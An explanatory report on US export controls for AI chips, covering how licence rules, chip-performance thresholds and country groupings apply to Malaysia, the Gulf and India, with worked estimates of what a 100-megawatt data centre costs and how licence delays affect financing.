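# US AI chip export controls and where data centres are built: Malaysia, the Gulf and India

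## How US chip export controls work

The United States restricts exports of the chips that run most advanced AI. A company needs an export licence to send these chips to certain countries, or to certain buyers anywhere in the world. An export licence is permission from the US government to send a controlled item to a given buyer, place or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, introduced the restrictions in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance programmes. The rules also affect other countries, because they make the chips easier to import into some than into others.

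Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and India are candidates for large AI data centres, and US law has treated them differently. Under the chip export rules of 2022 and 2023, buyers in Malaysia and India needed no licence unless they belonged to a Chinese group. Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia needed one from November 2023. It is hard to judge how much this difference has affected where data centres are built, compared with electricity, land, tax and demand, without knowing what the rules cover.

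A hyperscaler is a very large cloud company, such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon, that builds and runs its own data centres. In colocation, one company owns the building and the power supply, and tenants install their own servers. The industry measures a site by its IT capacity, the electrical power available to the servers, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100, a widely used AI chip, gives a maximum draw of up to 700 watts. A megawatt could therefore power about 1,400 H100s if the chips were the only load, but fewer in practice because the rest of each server draws power too.

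### Licences, and why they reach Taiwan

US chip export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies through the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Act covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Sending a server from California to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur is an export. If the buyer sells it on to a firm in Jakarta, the second shipment is a re-export. If the server stays in Malaysia but passes to another company, or its owner puts it to a different end use, that is an in-country transfer. Re-exports and in-country transfers are covered even when no American takes part, so a reseller outside the US can break US law by selling to a customer in another foreign country.

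Most AI chips are made outside the United States. Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, but TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes it, and the finished chip can go from Taiwan to a server assembler and then to a data centre without entering the United States. It is still subject to US export law because of the foreign direct product rule. This rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip plants depend on American design software and production tools, so the rule covers the leading AI chips almost wherever they are made.

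The rule also depends on where the chip is going. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to shipments bound for a list of countries. It also applied the rule to shipments anywhere in the world for companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This covers such a company whether it is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient or the end user. BIS also published a model certificate that firms in a supply chain can give one another, and a warning sign for chip plants to look for when a Chinese-owned customer places an order. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule for advanced computing items no longer has a geographical limit and now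 applies worldwide.

An export that requires a licence can still go ahead if the US government approves it. BIS and other agencies review each application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review with no presumption. Licence exceptions also let an exporter ship without applying if the transaction meets set conditions. Two countries can therefore both be subject to a licence requirement but have quite different prospects of getting chips.

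### Measuring a chip

The controls apply to chips above a certain power, so BIS needs a measure of power that works across designs. Since 2023 that measure has been total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number a chip processes. AI work often uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because a chip can process short numbers faster than long ones and the loss of precision matters little. Multiplying the chip's speed by the bit length puts speeds at different precisions on one scale. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

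The H100 shows how to do the sum, and where it can go wrong. The data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the SXM version of the chip, but with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen, on its *H100* page for users of its computing cluster, explains the asterisk: the figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips calculations whose inputs are zero, and without it the values are half. TPP uses the ordinary, dense figure. Half of 1,979 is 989.5, and

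989.5 × 16 = 15,832

so one H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800. The 8-bit figure gives the same answer: 3,958 with sparsity, 1,979 without, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. At 64 bits, the precision that much scientific simulation needs, the chip manages only 67 trillion operations a second and a TPP of 4,288. For a shipment the exporter adds up the chips. A server with eight H100s comes to about 126,700.

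BIS set the main threshold for the top tier of controls at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also falls into this tier if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a buyer could get round the first by ordering more small data-centre chips with the same combined power. BIS placed a band of mid-range chips below the top tier. Exporters could ship these under a licence exception, but had to give the government 25 days' notice if the chips were going to China. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, are not controlled if their TPP is under 4,800.

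### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The first rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security in October 2022, targeted only China. It required a licence for advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, bound for China (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). It also placed an end-use control, meaning a licence requirement that depends on what an item will be used for, on certain items intended for supercomputers in China.

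That version covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. A designer could avoid the rule by slowing the link without reducing arithmetic speed. A year later BIS acknowledged that some chips below the 2022 limits were nearly as capable of training AI models as the restricted ones. It dropped the bandwidth test, as the National Law Review (2023) reported, and adopted the thresholds set out above.

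The other weakness, which matters more for data centres, was that a licence requirement for China does little if a Chinese firm can obtain the chips in another country. In the October 2023 rule, BIS cited reporting that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and were operating and accessing data centres outside China that contained them. BIS was also worried about diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country not authorised to have them. It made two changes, both in force from 17 November 2023.

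One extended the licence requirement to more countries. A top-tier data-centre chip now needed a licence for any destination in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in group A:5 or A:6. Country groups are US lists of countries that share the same export treatment. D:1 is for national security concerns, D:4 for the spread of missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups A:5 and A:6 hold allies and other favoured partners.

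The other change was the headquarters test, which applies regardless of where the chips will be located. A seller that knows its chips are going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country needs a licence, even to deliver them to Malaysia or Germany. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to investigate. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), BIS reminded the industry in May 2026 that this requirement had never lapsed. The reminder was necessary because many firms were unsure which older provisions still applied after the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing that BIS declined to enforce.

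BIS announced a presumption of denial for China and the rest of D:5, and for companies from those countries wherever they operated, but a presumption of approval for the newly added countries. On paper, a Gulf buyer with no Chinese parent was therefore likely to get a licence, but it could not count on getting one quickly. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) describes approvals for the region as slow even after Washington had publicly welcomed the sales. For a developer paying for an empty building, a late licence may be nearly as costly as a refusal.

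In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy for China itself, moving some exports from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, as does the H100 on the figures above. Among other conditions, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. The presumption of denial remains for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese firm now has a better formal chance of a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one of its own in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

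### Why the Gulf needed licences and Malaysia and India did not

The official country lists determine which countries the 2023 rule covered. The table below shows each country's place on those lists in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) edition dated 1 January 2024, about six weeks after the rule took effect. The last two columns show how the rule applied to a data-centre chip such as the H100 if the buyer had no parent in China or another D:5 country.

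| Destination | Groups on 1 January 2024 | Licence needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | D:1, D:3, D:4, D:5 | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| United Arab Emirates | D:3, D:4 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Saudi Arabia | D:3, D:4 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Vietnam | D:1, D:3 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Israel | D:2, D:3, D:4, but also A:6 | No | None |
| India | A:5, and no D group | No | None |
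| Malaysia | No A or D group | No | None |

The licence requirement applied to the UAE and Saudi Arabia because both were in D:4, the missile list. They were also in D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, but the chip rule did not use that list. India was exempt on two grounds, since it was in no D group and was in A:5. Malaysia was exempt only because it was in no D group. Its sole listing was in group B, a long general list that also includes India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Vietnam, which competes for the same kind of investment in the same region, was in D:1, so the requirement applied to it.

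These classifications are much older than the AI boom. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2008), a September 2008 version of the lists, already shows two D entries each for the UAE and Saudi Arabia and three for India. BIS later removed India from those three country groups and added it to another because President Obama and Prime Minister Singh had agreed in November 2010 to cooperate more closely on export controls, as *Revisions to U.S. Export and Reexport Controls* explains. If India had still been on the missile list in 2023, with no A:5 or A:6 entry to offset it, the chip rule would have covered India as well.

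In 2023, BIS largely reused country groups that earlier officials had drawn up for other purposes. It cited the risk that chips would be diverted to China, but did not assess countries one by one. Malaysia's exemption and the Gulf's licence requirement were therefore not responses to how many data centres each was building, which makes it a little easier to study how the rules affected later construction. But power prices, climate and access to capital differ between these places at least as much as their legal treatment does.

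In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. That change alone would have ended the licence requirement for chips. However, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the Federal Register rule that made the change, keeps the requirement for everyone except government agencies and approved companies. Saudi Arabia stayed in D:4, the missile technology group.

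### Controlling a shipment and controlling use

Export law developed to govern things that cross borders, but a data centre sells time on machines that stay where they are. A customer on another continent can use those machines over a network without ever owning or receiving a chip. This is usually called remote access, and for a long time US export controls hardly covered it.

The position goes back to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered a company's questions about cloud computing, then a new business. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user and transmits no controlled software or technology, so the service itself is not subject to the export regulations. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality and was not the exporter of any results the customer obtained.

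Sending controlled software or non-public technical instructions to the user still counted as an export. An American provider also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in a D:4 country, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. This second requirement depended on the provider's knowledge, and the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers ran.

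In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014), BIS extended the reasoning to software that an online store's customers use on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, since the foreign user sends data to the server and receives processed data back. Even foreign government users could run certain restricted encryption programs this way on a server in the United States without a licence.

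Neither opinion was written with AI in mind, and in 2009 the stakes were small. Combined with the rules of 2022 and 2023, however, they left a gap. Suppose a Chinese company wants to use a thousand H100s. If it imports them into China, the seller needs a licence. If its Malaysian subsidiary buys them for a site in Johor, the seller still needs a licence because the headquarters test applies. But if a Malaysian-owned company buys the same chips, installs them in the same building and rents them to the Chinese company over a network, the purchase needs no licence, because Malaysia is not in any D group, and the rental is not an export.

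*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, interprets the earlier law as allowing data centres to offer remote access to users in places where the hardware could not have been shipped without a licence. The law is less clear when an operator buys an entire cluster for a single Chinese tenant, because one can argue that the tenant is the real end user of the chips and that the headquarters test applied all along. BIS has since made claims about the legal status of past arrangements with Chinese customers, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

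When BIS wrote the 2023 rule, it knew that the controls did not cover rented computing. It asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible further regulation, including a duty to know their customers, but did not regulate rentals at that time. Large rentals to Chinese firms remained unrestricted until the US remote-access rule of November 2026.

For the three years in between, a licence requirement slowed deliveries, but it also gave BIS control it otherwise lacked over how chips were used, because the government can attach conditions to a licence. The 2009 opinion had already recognised in principle that if a computer was shipped on terms restricting who could access it, those terms could continue to bind the owner even though the computing service itself was not controlled. The Gulf licences worked this way, and Just Security points out that the limits on Chinese remote access to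 data centres in the UAE depended on the licences and lapsed for buyers who no longer need them. Chips for Malaysia generally needed no licence, so there were no such conditions. An operator in Johor could get its chips sooner than one in Abu Dhabi and rent them to Chinese customers whom the Abu Dhabi operator might have had to turn away.

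## What a 100-megawatt AI data centre costs

The value of Johor's head start over Abu Dhabi depends on how much each month of waiting for a licence costs, and on whether cheaper electricity or a cheaper building can offset that cost. This section gives rough estimates for the same data centre in four places: Johor, Abu Dhabi, the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh and northern Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the United States. The data centre has 100 MW of IT capacity and holds the servers that Nvidia was selling in late 2026.

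The yearly cost of such a site has four parts:

yearly cost = annualised chips + annualised building + electricity + staff and tax

"Chips" here means complete servers and the network that joins them. The owner pays for servers and buildings at the start, so the formula spreads each purchase over its working life and adds the return that lenders and shareholders expect. The multiplier that does this is the capital recovery factor:

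factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the yearly cost of capital and n the number of years the asset lasts. Servers that last five years and cost 7% a year to finance have a factor of 0.244. The research organisation Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer, in *AI datacenter cost breakdown*, its model of a large American site. A dollar of servers therefore costs 24 cents a year and a dollar of building 13 cents. Those factors suit a strong borrower. As a benchmark, the consultancy BCG cites the joint venture behind Meta's Hyperion data centre, which has an A+ credit rating and raised money at a yield of 6.58%. The example starts with the same factors in all four places, so no country yet pays extra for risk.

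### The chips and the building

Nvidia's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. The brokerage Bernstein estimated in October 2026 that one rack costs $7.52 million and draws about 220 kW, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Bernstein also assumes that these racks use 90% of a site's IT power and other equipment uses the rest. On those figures, 100 MW of IT capacity supports 409 racks, or about 29,400 AI chips, for $3.08 billion, which is close to $31 million per MW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated $30 billion of IT hardware per gigawatt of server power, or $30 million per MW. At an annual cost factor of 0.24, the racks cost $738 million a year.

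This is the largest number in the example and one of the least certain. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gives quotes of $5 million to $7 million a rack. Bernstein's June figure, reported by 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, was $9.1 million, but the brokerage cut it four months later, mainly because it changed its assumptions about memory and storage. The yearly cost of the chips falls to $491 million at $5 million a rack and rises to $893 million at $9.1 million. The chips' working life matters even more. In Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW site costs $8.5 billion a year, but about $13 billion if the hardware lasts only three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

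Three of the four building-cost figures come from KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026), which compares ten locations using KPMG's own analysis and an index by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend. It lists costs per MW of $11.4 million in Johor, $9.2 million in Abu Dhabi and $6.5 million in Visakhapatnam, the port in Andhra Pradesh where Google is building. The Johor figure appears to be Turner & Townsend's $11.37 million for Kuala Lumpur, which Ngo (2025) reported in *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction*. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield's central estimate for Malaysia is lower, at $9.6 million, with a range of $6.9 million to $12.0 million, according to Phua (2026) in *Asia Pacific's Data Centre Market Faces Structural Cost Shift*. Its range for India is $5.9 million to $9.0 million.

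The $11 million figure for Virginia is an assumption. It lies between the figures for Charlotte, to the south ($9.5 million), and New Jersey, to the north ($12.9 million), in Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends*. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* gives a range of $8.9 million to $23.3 million across the United States and Canada, excluding chips, and CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) gives averages of $14 million to $16 million for the most demanding builds. At $15 million, the Virginia site would cost another $52 million a year.

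Turner & Townsend's index covers ordinary air-cooled buildings. Racks this dense need liquid-cooled buildings, which the firm finds cost 7% to 10% more in the United States. Applying that premium everywhere would add $6 million to $15 million a year without changing the ranking. Site acquisition is only 7% of the cost of a new American project, according to CRE Daily. Electrical and mechanical systems account for about four-fifths of the cost of a liquid-cooled building. KPMG's *Benchmarking capex and opex in the global data centre market* (2026) attributes cost differences between regions to building labour, regulation, utility constraints and operating wages.

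### Electricity

A data centre also needs power for cooling and for losses in its electrical equipment. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of a whole facility is typically about 1.3 times that of its IT equipment. With that overhead and the servers at full load all year, the site uses

100 MW × 1.3 × 8,760 hours = 1,138,800 MWh

or about 1.14 TWh. One US cent per kWh then changes the yearly bill by about $11.4 million.

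The assumptions of a 1.3 overhead and full load both push the bill up. The 1.3 figure reflects the capacity a site needs on its hottest and busiest day, and the average overhead is lower. Epoch AI's cost model uses 1.14, with a load of 71%. On those figures the site uses 0.71 TWh a year, and each cent per kWh adds $7.1 million to the annual bill. A hot climate brings the average overhead closer to 1.3. At 10 cents per kWh and full load, an overhead of 1.3 costs $14 million a year more than one of 1.14. A site in Johor or Abu Dhabi might pay that difference, while one in Virginia might avoid part of it.

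The same KPMG comparison gives average electricity prices of 6.5 cents per kWh in Abu Dhabi, 7.8 in Visakhapatnam and 13.5 in Johor. These prices are rough, because KPMG's Indian practice wrote the report to make the case for India, and it also lists Melbourne at 5.5 cents and Singapore as cheaper than Johor. For Virginia, the example uses Epoch AI's figure of 8.34 cents, an average of 2024 industrial prices across American states, weighted towards those with the most data-centre projects.

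The example allows $20 million a year for staff and tax in every location. Bernstein treats staff costs as negligible, but the allowance is crude for tax, which varies widely. A 6% sales tax on the servers would come to $185 million at the start, or $44 million a year, which would add as much to costs as a rise of almost 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in the price of electricity. Most American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and India offers some foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047.

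| Yearly cost, $ million | Johor | Abu Dhabi | Andhra Pradesh | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 738 | 738 | 738 | 738 |
| Building | 148 | 120 | 85 | 143 |
| Electricity | 154 | 74 | 89 | 95 |
| Staff and tax | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,060 | 952 | 932 | 996 |

A 100-megawatt data centre costs about 14% more in Johor, the most expensive of the four locations, than in Andhra Pradesh, the cheapest. Chips make up 70% to 79% of each total and electricity 8% to 15%. The power bills in Johor and Abu Dhabi differ by $80 million, only a fifth of the gap between the low and high estimates of chip costs.

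In *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, also found that the total costs of a 100 MW site are similar in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. It estimates that energy is cheaper in the United States, however, whereas KPMG's price for Abu Dhabi suggests the reverse. The institute calls its estimates provisional, partly because nobody had yet built a site of that size in the Emirates. It concludes that if the totals are about right, a basic cost advantage does not explain why American cloud companies want to build there.

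For a colocation company, whose tenants buy the chips, the yearly cost is $322 million in Johor, about two-thirds more than the $194 million in Andhra Pradesh. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* models a colocation site in five countries and finds that utilities, mainly electricity, account for more of the variation in cost than anything else. So a building owner may have good reason to look for cheap power, while the tenant who pays for the chips cares much less about it.

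### Six months late

Now suppose that the site opens half a year behind schedule. The loss depends on which item is missing.

A building that is ready before its chips are licensed stands idle. If the operator has not yet paid for the chips, a six-month delay costs half the building's annualised cost, or $60 million in Abu Dhabi, $42 million in Andhra Pradesh, and a little over $70 million in Johor or Virginia. A colocation owner would count the lost rent instead. McKinsey puts rents for large tenants at $150 to $200 per kW a month, so the owner of 100 MW would lose $90 million to $120 million in six months. CBRE's *Northern Virginia extends lead as largest U.S. data center market in 2025* gives asking rates of $155 to $185, which puts the loss there at $93 million to $111 million.

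A late grid connection can cost far more, because the servers may already be in place. Half a year of idle chips adds $369 million. In Abu Dhabi, this brings the total to about $430 million, nearly six times the site's annual electricity bill. Estimating the loss from revenue gives a similar figure. The site has to earn $952 million a year to break even, so six months without customers means $476 million in lost sales, less $37 million saved on electricity, for a net loss of $439 million. If customers would have paid 10% above break-even, the delay costs about $48 million more.

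Waiting for a licence can also cause the larger loss if the buyer has to pay for its servers before approval. A buyer that has not yet paid mostly postpones its revenue, because its chips both enter and leave service six months later. It may even get a better model. Idle servers are worse for their owner, because newer hardware lowers what customers will pay for the old. NVIDIA advertises that Vera Rubin runs AI models at a tenth of the cost of its previous generation, Blackwell. Even if buyers see only part of that saving, a Blackwell server loses some of its earning power while it sits without electricity.

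The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American site more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its value. Half of that, about $250 million for a six-month delay, falls between the two cases above. Carnegie also calculates that companies should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a year sooner. Both results are consistent with the figures here. At Epoch AI's lower consumption, doubling a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $59 million a year, and fifteen years of such payments, discounted at 7%, are worth about $540 million today.

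A grid connection often takes longer to get than an export licence. McKinsey reports that the average wait for a connection now exceeds four years, and that some key components take more than three years to arrive. In India, according to Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update 2025*, builders of transmission lines fell 42% short of their target in the 2025 financial year, and a data centre can need up to 30 separate clearances. Phua counts Johor among the hubs where grid limits are lengthening connection times. A licence that takes six months adds no delay if the developer can apply early and the substation takes longer anyway. It adds the most delay where everything else moves quickly. Carnegie ranks the United States and the Emirates as the most competitive of the countries it compared, in large part because big projects there move fastest, even though the Emirates needed licences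 for years.

### When cheap power is worth the wait

A developer may have to choose between a site with expensive electricity that can open now and one with cheaper electricity that will open six months later. Dividing the cost of the delay by the yearly saving on electricity gives the number of years it takes to recover that cost. The table uses the Abu Dhabi costs, with consumption of 1.14 TWh a year and no discounting.

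| Saving on electricity | Saving per year | Only the building idle ($60m) | Building and chips idle ($430m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per kWh | $11m | 5 years | 38 years |
| 2 cents per kWh | $23m | 3 years | 19 years |
| 7 cents per kWh | $80m | 9 months | 5 years |

Power prices differ by seven cents per kilowatt-hour between Johor and Abu Dhabi, and by roughly two cents between Virginia and Abu Dhabi. Cheaper power easily justifies choosing a site when the gap is wide and nobody has bought the chips. It doesn't when the gap is a cent or two and the chips are already depreciating, because the savings would take 19 years to offset the depreciation, longer than any current server will run.

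In the bottom right-hand case, whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how long the savings last. Over a five-year life for the chips, savings of $80 million a year discounted at 7% are worth $327 million today, less than the cost of the delay. Over fifteen years, a plausible life for the building, they are worth $726 million. Waiting therefore makes sense for a company that expects to refill the hall with new servers two or three times, but not for one that needs computing for a particular model. With cheaper racks, at $5 million each, the payback period falls to under four years. With Epoch AI's lower figure for consumption, it rises to almost nine.

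Most developers behave as if they were in the right-hand column. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* names how quickly a site can get power as the main criterion for choosing it, ahead of community support, latency and closeness to customers. McKinsey writes that a better schedule is often worth more than a lower cost. Both firms sell advice to the industry, but their view fits the arithmetic as long as chips account for most of the cost.

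### Distance from users

Latency is the delay between sending a request over a network and receiving the reply. Part of it comes from distance. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so every 1,000 km between user and server adds at least 10 milliseconds to a round trip. The actual delay is longer because cables do not run straight.

A model can be trained far from the people who ordered it because no user is waiting for a reply. The operator puts the chips in one building or on one campus because they constantly exchange results, but the customer sends the data only once and collects the finished model at the end. Sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a link of 100 gigabits a second takes about 22 hours, which is short compared with a training run of several weeks. China has taken advantage of this in its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" policy, under which, McKinsey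 writes, new capacity is moving from the coastal cities to western regions with plentiful energy.

Distance from users matters for some kinds of inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, but not for others. A chatbot that takes several seconds to compose an answer can run an ocean away without bothering its users. Spoken conversation, automated trading and software that calls a model many times in sequence tolerate much less delay. Mumbai and northern Virginia are nearly 13,000 km apart, so a round trip takes at least 0.13 seconds, and a program in Mumbai that makes 200 calls in sequence to a model in Virginia loses at least 26 seconds to distance. McKinsey expects a few very large training campuses and a wider network of inference sites near users, and gives closeness to users as one reason London and Singapore still attract investment despite their costs.

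A data centre can serve users in other countries with little delay. OpenAI has said that its planned site in Abu Dhabi could serve users within 2,000 miles, about half of the world's population, according to Informa Connect. The minimum round trip at that distance is 32 milliseconds. Johor can serve neighbouring Singapore with almost no added delay. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Johor, a minimum round trip of 38 milliseconds. For a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor, that delay doesn't affect training and barely affects most inference, so the location of the chips is a poor guide to who uses them.

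### Lending against permission

Few developers can pay $4 billion for a site and its servers out of their own funds. A lender earns a fixed rate of interest if the project goes well and may lose part of its principal if it does not, so a small chance of failure has a large effect on the terms it offers. Take a one-year loan of $100 on which the lender wants an expected return of 7%. If there is a 10% chance that the US government refuses a licence and the lender then recovers only $60, it has to charge 12.2%:

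(107 − 0.1 × 60) ÷ 0.9 = 112.2

A longer loan lets the lender spread that premium over more years, but each extra percentage point on the cost of capital still adds about $27 million a year to the cost of the Abu Dhabi site, assuming the servers last five years and the building fifteen. This is equivalent to adding 2.4 cents to the price of each kWh. Three extra points would cancel all the savings from Abu Dhabi's electricity being cheaper than Johor's.

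Export controls can also make a lender's collateral harder to sell. If a borrower defaults, the lender expects to sell the servers or find a new operator for them. Where chips need a licence, the next buyer may need one as well. With fewer possible buyers, the servers take longer to sell and fetch a lower price, while losing value every month. A building holds its value better, but only if another tenant wants it. A landlord in northern Virginia, where 0.5% of capacity is vacant, has a good chance of finding one, but a site built for one foreign customer may have no obvious second tenant.

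The tenant's legal position therefore affects the loan. CBRE notes that some landlords will lease large amounts of space to companies without an investment-grade credit rating, while others accept only the biggest technology firms. A tenant whose right to use the chips depends on US policy poses a similar problem, even if it has plenty of cash, because it could become unable to use what it rents. The lender can charge a higher rate, lend less, or withhold the money until the licence arrives. If the lender withholds the money, the developer has to fund the building with its own capital during the months when it earns nothing.

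A country without a licence requirement avoids only some of this cost. Loans and buildings can outlast a rule, so a lender to a Malaysian site in 2025 had to consider whether Washington would still exempt Malaysia when the servers needed replacing. By August 2026, three months before the exemption ended, the law firm Pinsent Masons was telling developers and investors in Malaysia that failures in checking chip purchases carried legal and reputational risk (*What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom*, 2026).

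## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

Lenders had good reason to doubt that Malaysia's exemption would last, because the US government had already written a rule to end it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export top-tier AI chips to any country. It also capped the computing power that buyers in most countries could import. The Biden administration published the rule on 15 January 2025, in its last week, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

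Exporters never had to comply with the caps, so the caps cannot explain where data centres were built. But the rule was the first US attempt to ration AI chips worldwide, and its limits show how far Washington was prepared to go in deciding where large data centres could be built.

### Three tiers of countries

The rule divided the world into three groups, commonly called tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies. Ten were members of the European Union: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had acted against diversion and where it expected firms to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company there could receive chips without a licence if it certified that it would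 meet certain conditions. Its headquarters and its ultimate parent also had to be in the top tier, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify.

The bottom tier was Macau and country group D:5, which includes China. The rule left the strict controls on them as they were.

The middle tier included every country on neither of the other two lists, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. India, Malaysia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were in this tier, as were Singapore, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union.

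The tiers were not based on the older country groups. India's place in A:5 had helped to keep it free of the 2023 licence requirement, but did not put it in the top tier. Buyers in India and Malaysia, who had not needed a licence, would have needed one with a ceiling. The change would have been smaller for buyers in the Gulf, who already needed a licence and would now have had a published limit and a published way around it. For the first time since 2023, the rules would have treated all four countries the same.

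### Caps, small orders and approved operators

For each middle-tier country, BIS set an allocation of 790 million TPP, the measure of chip power explained earlier, to cover the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the TPP of one H100 gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

BIS would presume approval for licence applications until a country reached its allocation, and would then refuse them. It could raise the allocation by up to 100% if the country's government gave assurances about protecting the chips. Every country started with the same allocation, although India has about forty times Malaysia's population.

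An applicant had to show a firm purchase order, but the order could depend on approval of the licence. That would have helped buyers avoid paying for servers they could not yet use. A licence normally lasted one year.

Small orders needed no licence. Exporters could send any one company up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, as long as the company had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country. They had to ship to the company that would own the chips, not through a distributor, and obtain a certificate that the company was within its yearly limit. BIS wanted universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses to be able to buy what they needed, and it regarded these quantities as far too small to train the most advanced models.

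Anyone planning a large site would have wanted to become a "validated end user", a data-centre operator that BIS had approved in advance. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the new rule split it into two types.

A **national** validated end user could build up computing power in a given country to a limit that rose each quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep each operator about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need.

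A **universal** validated end user had to come from a top-tier country. A single approval let it build anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but it had to give BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. Its limits were based on the total AI computing power owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. It could place no more than 25% of that total outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier. A company based in the United States also had to keep at least half of the total in the United States.

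The table converts the fixed limits into H100s and electricity, using an assumed 1.4 kW of IT capacity per chip. This is twice what the chip itself draws, to allow for the rest of the server and the network.

| Limit | Million TPP | H100s | IT capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 2.4 MW |
| Country allocation, 2025–27 | 790 | 49,900 | 70 MW |
| Country allocation, doubled | 1,580 | 99,800 | 140 MW |
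| National operator, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| National operator, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 378 MW |
| National operator, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 448 MW |

The country allocation of 70 MW applied only to chips that buyers obtained through ordinary licences. BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips for approved operators, national or universal, did not count towards it. A country could have several national operators, each with its own limit. Five of them in Malaysia could together have owned 1.6 million H100s in 2027, 32 times the country allocation. The rule was therefore much tighter on companies that BIS had not vetted than on countries as such.

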